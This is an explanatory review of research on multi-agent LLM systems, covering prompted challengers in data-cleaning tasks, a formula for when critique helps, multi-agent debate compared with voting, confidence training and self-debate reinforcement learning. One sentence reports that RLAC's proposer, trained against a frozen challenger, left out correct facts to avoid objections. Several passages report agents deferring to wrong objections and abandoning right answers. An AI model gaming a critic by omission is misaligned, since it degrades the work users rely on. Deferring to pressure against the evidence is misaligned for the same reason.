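*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared data-cleaning tasks where a prompted challenger helps and ones where it does harm. In the most successful task, Claude 4 Sonnet looked for wrong entries in 100 tables where the correct answers were known. When a challenger questioned the model's findings for up to three rounds, the model's F1 rose from 0.191 to 0.465, and it did better on 80 of the tables.

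Parmar and colleagues attribute this gain to the challenger removing false alarms, and precision did rise from 0.279 to 0.685. But recall also rose, from 0.172 to 0.441. Removing false alarms cannot raise recall, so the exchange must also have led the model to find errors it had missed. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because a majority vote among five separate attempts scored only 0.176.

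The benefit varied between models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 gained only 7–8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 31, but most of its original answers had failed because the scoring program couldn't read their format. With stricter formatting instructions, the gain was about one point.

The results were different when the model had to write a workflow, a series of operations for cleaning a table. The main measure was the share of operations that referred to an existing column. In the first experiment, Claude's score hardly changed, while the other three models' scores fell by 13–16 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a larger experiment with Claude found a significant fall of 7 points.

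The transcripts suggest why. The challenger raised more than 23 points per task, and Claude accepted 95% of them. About half of the operations Claude added in response addressed problems that did not exist.

Gentler prompts did not reliably solve this. In a task of filling in missing values, all six versions of the challenger's prompt made Claude less accurate. The worst version used a checklist that had the challenger check whether a proposed value already appeared in the table. That is a sensible way to look for typing errors, but a missing value may appear nowhere else, and the challenger rejected two-thirds of the valid answers.

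Parmar and colleagues then let the challenger write and run Python code to check the table. They also tried making the proposer act only on objections that cited specific evidence from the data.

| Set-up for Claude | Operations that refer to a real column |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 81.4% |
| Proposer checks its own work by running code | 80.1% |
| Challenger without code | 74.3% |
| Challenger with code | 81.7% |
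| Challenger with code, and proposer requires evidence | 86.7% |

Only the last arrangement was significantly better than the proposer alone. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the challenger has to be a separate agent, because the proposer gained nothing from the same tools, but the results do not quite establish this. The successful arrangement differs from self-checking in having a separate challenger and also in requiring evidence. Without that requirement, a separate challenger with code scored less than two points higher than self-checking. A second agent also seems unnecessary for this task, since a few lines of ordinary code can check whether a column exists.

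### When a challenge is worth making

Parmar and colleagues summarize the problem in a formula. Let g be the share of items that the proposer gets right, c the share that the challenger judges correctly, and r the chance that the proposer repairs an error after the challenger finds it. There are four possibilities for each item:

| Proposer | Challenger | Share of items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
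| Right | Approves | g × c | stays right |
| Right | Objects | g × (1 − c) | becomes wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | (1 − g) × c | becomes right with probability r |
| Wrong | Approves | (1 − g) × (1 − c) | stays wrong |

The challenge therefore improves accuracy when

(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c).

Suppose c = 0.9 and r = 0.7. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, the challenger repairs 12.6% of the items and spoils 8%, so accuracy rises to 84.6%. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, the same challenger repairs 6.3% and spoils 9%, so accuracy falls to 87.3%. The challenger breaks even when the proposer is right about 86% of the time. A useful challenger may therefore start to lower accuracy if the developer upgrades only the proposer.

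If every error the challenger finds can be repaired (r = 1), the condition reduces to c > g, so the challenger must be more accurate than the proposer. When repairs are harder, the challenger needs a larger advantage. Parmar and colleagues roughly estimate r = 0.2 for open-ended tasks. At that value, a proposer that is right half the time needs a challenger that is right more than 83% of the time.

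The formula uses one number for the challenger's accuracy, although missed errors and false alarms have different effects. In the earlier set of 100 answers with ten errors, the thorough challenger finds eight errors and raises nine false alarms. It does harm even if every repair succeeds, because it fixes eight answers and spoils nine. The selective challenger finds six errors and raises two false alarms, so it helps if more than a third of the repairs succeed. The formula would put the required repair rate at 57%, based on the selective challenger's overall accuracy of 94%.

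It is simpler to count objections. If the proposer acts on all of them, the challenge helps when the challenger's precision is above

1 / (1 + r).

That is 59% when r = 0.7 and 83% when r = 0.2. Recall affects the size of the benefit, but not whether there is one.

Another assumption is that the proposer is equally likely to act on sound objections and false alarms. Requiring evidence is valuable because it makes the proposer more likely to act on the sound ones. In the example with a 90% accurate proposer, suppose it acts on 90% of the sound objections but only 30% of the false alarms. It then repairs 5.7% of the items and spoils 2.7%, so the challenger becomes useful instead of harmful. The formula also does not allow for the proposer examining a false alarm and keeping its original answer.

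The formula also treats every item as equally easy to judge. If the two agents have the same blind spots, the challenger will do worst on exactly the items that the proposer gets wrong. In the example with an 80% accurate proposer, suppose the challenger still approves 90% of the right answers but catches only half of the wrong ones. It then repairs 7% of all answers instead of 12.6%, which is less than the 8% it spoils.

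Finally, the items have to be independent, but one bad change to a workflow can ruin the steps that follow. Parmar and colleagues try to account for this by multiplying the difference between repairs and damage by 1 − ρβ, where ρ measures how closely the steps depend on each other and β measures how many later steps one bad objection corrupts. This correction seems wrong, because they say dependence makes the harm worse, but a factor between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. With fully dependent steps (ρ = 1) and their estimate of 1.3 for β, the factor is −0.3, which would turn a predicted harm into a benefit.

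Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all their task types and had no false positives in 19 published comparisons. But they mostly labelled the challenger's accuracy "high" or "low" instead of measuring it, so the labels could have been chosen to fit the results. For error detection, they estimated c from the precision of the final answers after the debate, so the prediction depended partly on the result.

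One reason they suggest for the failure of self-checking is that an agent judges its own work about as accurately as it produces it, so c is roughly equal to g. If so, with g = 0.814 and r = 0.2, the formula predicts a loss of about 12 percentage points, but the actual loss was 1.3 points. The agent may have rejected few of its own operations, or the estimate of r may be too low.

The formula is more useful for tallying results than for predicting them. In the task with missing values, the proposer alone answered 38 of 50 questions correctly. The challenge corrected one wrong answer but turned seven right ones wrong, leaving 32 correct. Before deploying a challenger, a developer can count both kinds of change on a small set of questions with known answers, without estimating c or r.

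Task type is an imperfect guide to whether a challenger helps. A challenger also helped Claude propose corrections for wrong entries, raising F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. This is a generation task, but the challenger could compare each correction with the table.

### Errors of omission

The formula counts items the proposer got wrong, not requirements it forgot. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) gives an example of how this can matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote technical documents, and two other models reviewed them. One challenged unnecessary complexity, and the other looked for security gaps and ways the design could fail. If the writer rejected a suggestion, a model that had not made the suggestion settled the dispute.

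| Task | Change in score compared with the writer alone |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Review of a proposal | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

In the requirements analysis, the writer had to cover everything a system needed to do. The reviewers recommended cuts, the document became 17% shorter on average, and its completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Telling the first reviewer to look for missing requirements reduced but did not eliminate the damage. *RLAC*'s proposer also left out correct facts when it trained against a frozen challenger, though in that case the omissions were a way to avoid objections.

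A more basic problem may have been that the reviewers saw too little of each document. To save computation, Zhou and colleagues showed them only 3,000 characters, roughly a page. A reviewer can spot an unnecessary component on one page, but it can't tell whether the rest of the document covers a requirement.

The figures are also uncertain. There was only one task of each type, with five runs per set-up, and the model that wrote the documents also gave these scores. The scores it gave rose by 10.1% overall. A second scorer, which was also one of the reviewers, found an improvement of only 2.7%, which was not statistically significant.

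### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

A prompted challenger objects because someone told it to, like a devil's advocate on a committee. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. In an experiment she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. A third person agreed, sincerely favored a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

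The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly produced thoughts that supported their original view, while sincere dissent encouraged people to consider other possibilities. In a follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent again worked better, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view they were arguing for.

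Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers. People tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and groups whose members really disagreed did this less than groups that used a devil's advocate. Nemeth said in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that meeting someone who truly believes something different stimulates a person's thinking in a way that role-playing does not.

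These experiments are a weak guide to AI agents because they measured how people thought and searched for information, not whether an objection identified a real error. Claude also seems to have the opposite problem from people, who may defend their original view too firmly after hearing a devil's advocate. In the workflow task, Claude accepted 95% of the challenger's points, including many that were wrong.

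Researchers could easily repeat Nemeth's experiment with models by giving a proposer the same objections and changing only whether the prompt describes them as sincere or assigned. Parmar and colleagues came fairly close when they replaced the labels "Generator" and "Critic" with "Agent A" and "Agent B". With the new labels, challengers rejected bad steps more bluntly, and the share of operations that referred to real columns rose by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

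## Debate among equals compared with taking a vote

Some systems have no challenger at all. Several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues introduced a widely copied version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), with three copies of one model:

1. Each agent answers the question by itself and explains its reasoning.
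2. Each agent receives the question again, along with its own answer and everyone else's.
3. A prompt asks the agent to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer.
4. After a few rounds of this, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Researchers call this multi-agent debate. Unlike the debates before a judge described earlier, it gives no agent the job of finding errors or a reward for finding them. Suppose three agents have to say whether 1900 was a leap year. Two say yes because 1900 is divisible by 4, and the third says no because it is not divisible by 400. In the next round, the third agent can follow its instructions by pointing out the rule the others missed, by repeating its answer without mentioning theirs, or by deciding that two agents are more likely to be right than one.

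A developer can prompt agents to disagree more. One prompt in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tells every agent to look for weaknesses in all positions, including its own, and not to agree merely to reach consensus. But each agent still has its own answer to defend, and the prompt doesn't reward any agent for exposing a mistake.

In early experiments, debating groups did better than a single agent on tests of arithmetic and strategic reasoning, and several papers reported that debate also beat a simple vote. The comparison with a vote matters more, because agents can vote without debating.

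### Voting without the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the improvement came from voting alone. They gave seven sets of 100–300 questions to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately to five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows Qwen's accuracy. The last column shows its accuracy when the agents voted after two rounds of discussion, in which each agent read all the others' answers.

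| Test | Single agent | Vote | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Completing a passage | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
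| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

Llama averaged 62.0% alone, 72.4% with a vote and 69.3% with the same kind of debate. Letting each agent read only some of the others raised the debate average to 69.9%. Longer debates tended to do worse, and Qwen's average fell to 70.5% after five rounds.

The vote's lead in the Qwen averages comes from the arithmetic test. Without that test, the two methods are almost level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. But the debate used fifteen answers and much longer prompts, while the vote used only five answers, so even a tie favours the vote. In smaller tests with GPT-4, the two methods were never more than 1.5 percentage points apart.

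Part of debate's early success may have come from how some studies extracted final answers, using software that sometimes marked right answers wrong. On school mathematics, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method, but the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7% when the agents wrote their final answers in a fixed format. Perhaps agents that had read each other's answers wrote their own in a form the software could handle. The test used a newer model than the 2023 study, so it doesn't prove that the original gains were due to measurement error.

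### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion alone may not help. Suppose each agent's belief is an urn of ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads all five agents' answers, including its own, and for each answer adds a matching ball to its urn.

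On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected share of right balls after one round is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%,

the same as before. In a particular discussion, the share may rise to 73% if all five agents answer correctly, or fall to 53% if only two do, but the gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale.

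Voting helps in this example. The majority of five separate answers is right 68.3% of the time. One round of discussion before the vote lowers this slightly to 67.5%, because an unlucky set of first answers misleads all the agents. The discussion also requires five more answers, for a total of ten. A vote on ten separate answers, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 73.3% of the time.

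The argument rests on strong assumptions. All the agents start with the same beliefs, each reads every answer, and, most importantly, they count the answers and ignore the reasons. An agent in this model that reads the leap-year discussion adds two balls for "yes" and one for "no", and the rule about 400 has no effect. Any benefit from discussion would have to come from recognizing the better argument, which agents in this model cannot do.

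The theory also fits the experiments only roughly. The agents' average accuracy, measured before the vote, stayed almost flat over five rounds on most tests. But Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, it was only 54% in the first recorded round, although an agent working alone averaged 81.4%. Discussion seems to have lowered accuracy in these cases, whereas the theory predicts no change on average.

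### How groups lose right answers

Choi and colleagues estimated what discussion could achieve if agents never gave up a right answer. They used an answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, Qwen's group accuracy was 82.9%, six points above the vote. This overstates what discussion could achieve, because the method also locks in lucky guesses. A practical version, which needs no answer key, made agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It reached 76.3% after two rounds, still slightly below the vote.

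Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied groups of models with mixed abilities. They applied Du and colleagues' procedure to groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, so debate again used more computation.

Across ten groups and three tests, discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the differences were small. The largest fall was from 40% to 28% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain was 5.6 points, also on MMLU, in a group with one agent of each kind.

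Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else agreed with it. Deferring can be sensible, because an agent that disagrees with everyone is often mistaken, but it wastes the knowledge of an agent that has noticed something the others missed. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a fixed payoff for each correct answer. Like the points that developers write into other prompts, the promised payoff helped little, and in many cases the agents abandoned right answers more often.

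Debates can also drift away from the problem. For *Stay Focused* (2025), eight experts examined 170 debates that had done so. The most common causes were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and unclear writing (25%). Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that copies of one model debating each other often did worse on hard tests than a single model working alone.

### Unanimous and wrong

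An agent in a debate attempts the same question several times, and might change its answer even if it read nothing new. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the extra attempts from that of the discussion. Three copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers three times. In debate, the agents read each other's responses between revisions. In the comparison condition, reflection, each agent reread only its own. The agents gave the same number of answers in both conditions, though the debaters had more to read.

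| Model | Accuracy: debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The other two gains do not show that debate beats a vote using the same amount of compute, because the vote counted only the three first answers, while the debate produced twelve. The increase in unanimous wrong answers is better evidence about the effect of discussion, since the number of rounds was equal.

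Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures on the same questions. If their mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. In a longer experiment, on questions that had initially divided the agents, twelve rounds of debate left them worth only 1.02–1.07 voters. After twelve rounds of reflection, they were worth 1.70–2.10.

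When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the debaters settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. In those cases, discussion removed the dissent without changing the answer. In the leap-year example, a 2–1 vote for "yes" gives a reader some reason to check the calendar, while a 3–0 vote looks like confirmation. Code reviewers that talk until they agree can mislead readers in the same way.

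When Batra and colleagues removed parts of the agents' messages, another agent's reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as that agent's answer alone did. This suggests that, contrary to the urn model, agents respond to arguments as well as to the number of agents giving each answer. But a plausible argument for a wrong answer can also influence them.

The reasoning that agents write after changing their minds may not explain the change. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the messages, before they wrote any reasoning. In debate, 49–65% of the eventual changes of answer had already happened by that point, compared with 13–35% in reflection.

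### Varied answers and stated confidence

Human groups benefit when their members start with varied opinions and say how sure they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to add both to debates among five copies of a model.

The first change was to generate ten answers and start the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. But this selection discards information about how often the model gives each answer. Suppose seven of the ten answers are "12" and the other three are "10", "14" and "15". The five selected answers are two 12s and one of each of the others, so the lead of "12" over each other answer shrinks from 7–1 to 2–1. The agents then have to work out which answer is best.

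The second change was to have each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to report its confidence accurately and make use of other agents' scores. If w is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the confidence part of the reward is proportional to

log w for a right answer, and log(1 − w) for a wrong one.

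Before scaling, an agent that is 90% confident loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. It receives a separate part of its reward for correct answers.

In the urn model, confidence determines how much weight each answer adds. If three right answers add 0.8 each and two wrong ones add 0.6 each, the share of right balls rises from 6/10, or 60%, to 8.4/13.6, or about 62%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected share rises as long as more confident answers are more likely to be right.

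The next table averages the eight test scores they report for each model. (Two of the eight come from parts of a larger test that is also included.)

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

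With both changes, debate beat the vote on every test. On school mathematics, for example, Qwen scored 84.7% with ordinary debate, 90.8% with a vote and 93.2% with both changes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 33.9%, 33.5% and 36.1%, in the same order. Debate with only the varied starting answers scored about two points below the vote on the full MMLU test, perhaps because the selection weakened majorities that were already right.

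The full method used far more computation than the vote. It generated ten candidates, ran five rounds and needed extra training, while the vote used only five answers. Accurate confidence scores could also improve a vote without any discussion, by giving more weight to confident answers, so these results don't show how much the discussion contributed.

There is only weak evidence that the variety of starting answers in ordinary debates makes much difference. Over 26,624 debates per model, the number of different starting answers correlated with the gain from debate at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Variety therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how much debate helped.

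### Training models to use each other's answers

Another reply is that models do poorly in debates because their training teaches them to work alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, addressed this with a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning:

1. The model tries a mathematics problem eight times.
2. The system picks two of its solutions. In the more successful version, these give the most common answer and the second most common.
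3. The model reads both solutions, in random order, and tries the problem again several times.
4. Every attempt, before or after reading, earns +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The model therefore gets no reward for agreeing, and has an incentive to identify the solution that contains the mistake. The random order prevents it from learning to favour the first solution.

In the urn model, this training adds further balls after each round, based on how the agent itself assesses the arguments. If that assessment favours the truth, the expected share of right balls rises. Liu and colleagues show that the gains shrink with each round, while the agents' answers become more alike and a vote among them becomes less useful. This may explain why accuracy on most of their tests rose in the early rounds and then fell.

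They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen3-8B on four sets of mathematics problems, with one round of debate.

| Training | Vote (5 answers) | Debate (10 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, debate was slightly worse than a vote, but after self-debate training it was nearly five points better. The benefit was smaller for weaker models. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points from debate after self-debate training, and a 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7.

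Debate still used twice as many answers as the vote, and self-debate training also generated extra attempts at each problem. Liu and colleagues separately tested votes on more answers from the same trained 8-billion-parameter model, using 32 answers on each of the three contest sets and four on the remaining set, MATH500. The votes averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. On MATH500, the four-answer vote scored 88.4% and the ten-answer debate 88.2%. The contest votes used more computation than the debate, so a fair comparison on those sets would need a ten-answer vote, which is missing. But a developer who trains a model this way may get much of the benefit without holding any debates after training.

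### Feedback on research papers

All these tests have short answers that agents can vote on. A vote is less useful for an essay or a review, because no two agents will write the same one. For open-ended work, the natural comparison is between a group discussion and a single response from one model.

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested multi-agent debate in economics. They built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to beat a single pass by a leading model. Researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, each received three AI reports on their own paper. They ranked the reports by how useful they would be for improving the paper, without knowing which system had written which. Havranek and Irsova registered their plan in advance, which makes it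 harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32–1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16–0.95). If everyone ranked all three reports without ties, the average positions were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research.

All the reports had the same template and a similar length, so writing more could not help or hurt the debate tools. The difference in computation favoured debate, since paper-workshop used about 30 times as many tokens as the single pass. The result applies to two particular tools and to finished papers in one field. It also reflects how useful the authors found the reports, and an author may undervalue an objection that is correct but unwelcome.

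An AI judge would have led to a different conclusion. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked a paper's real journal referee report last, while authors who remembered the report usually ranked it first and never last.
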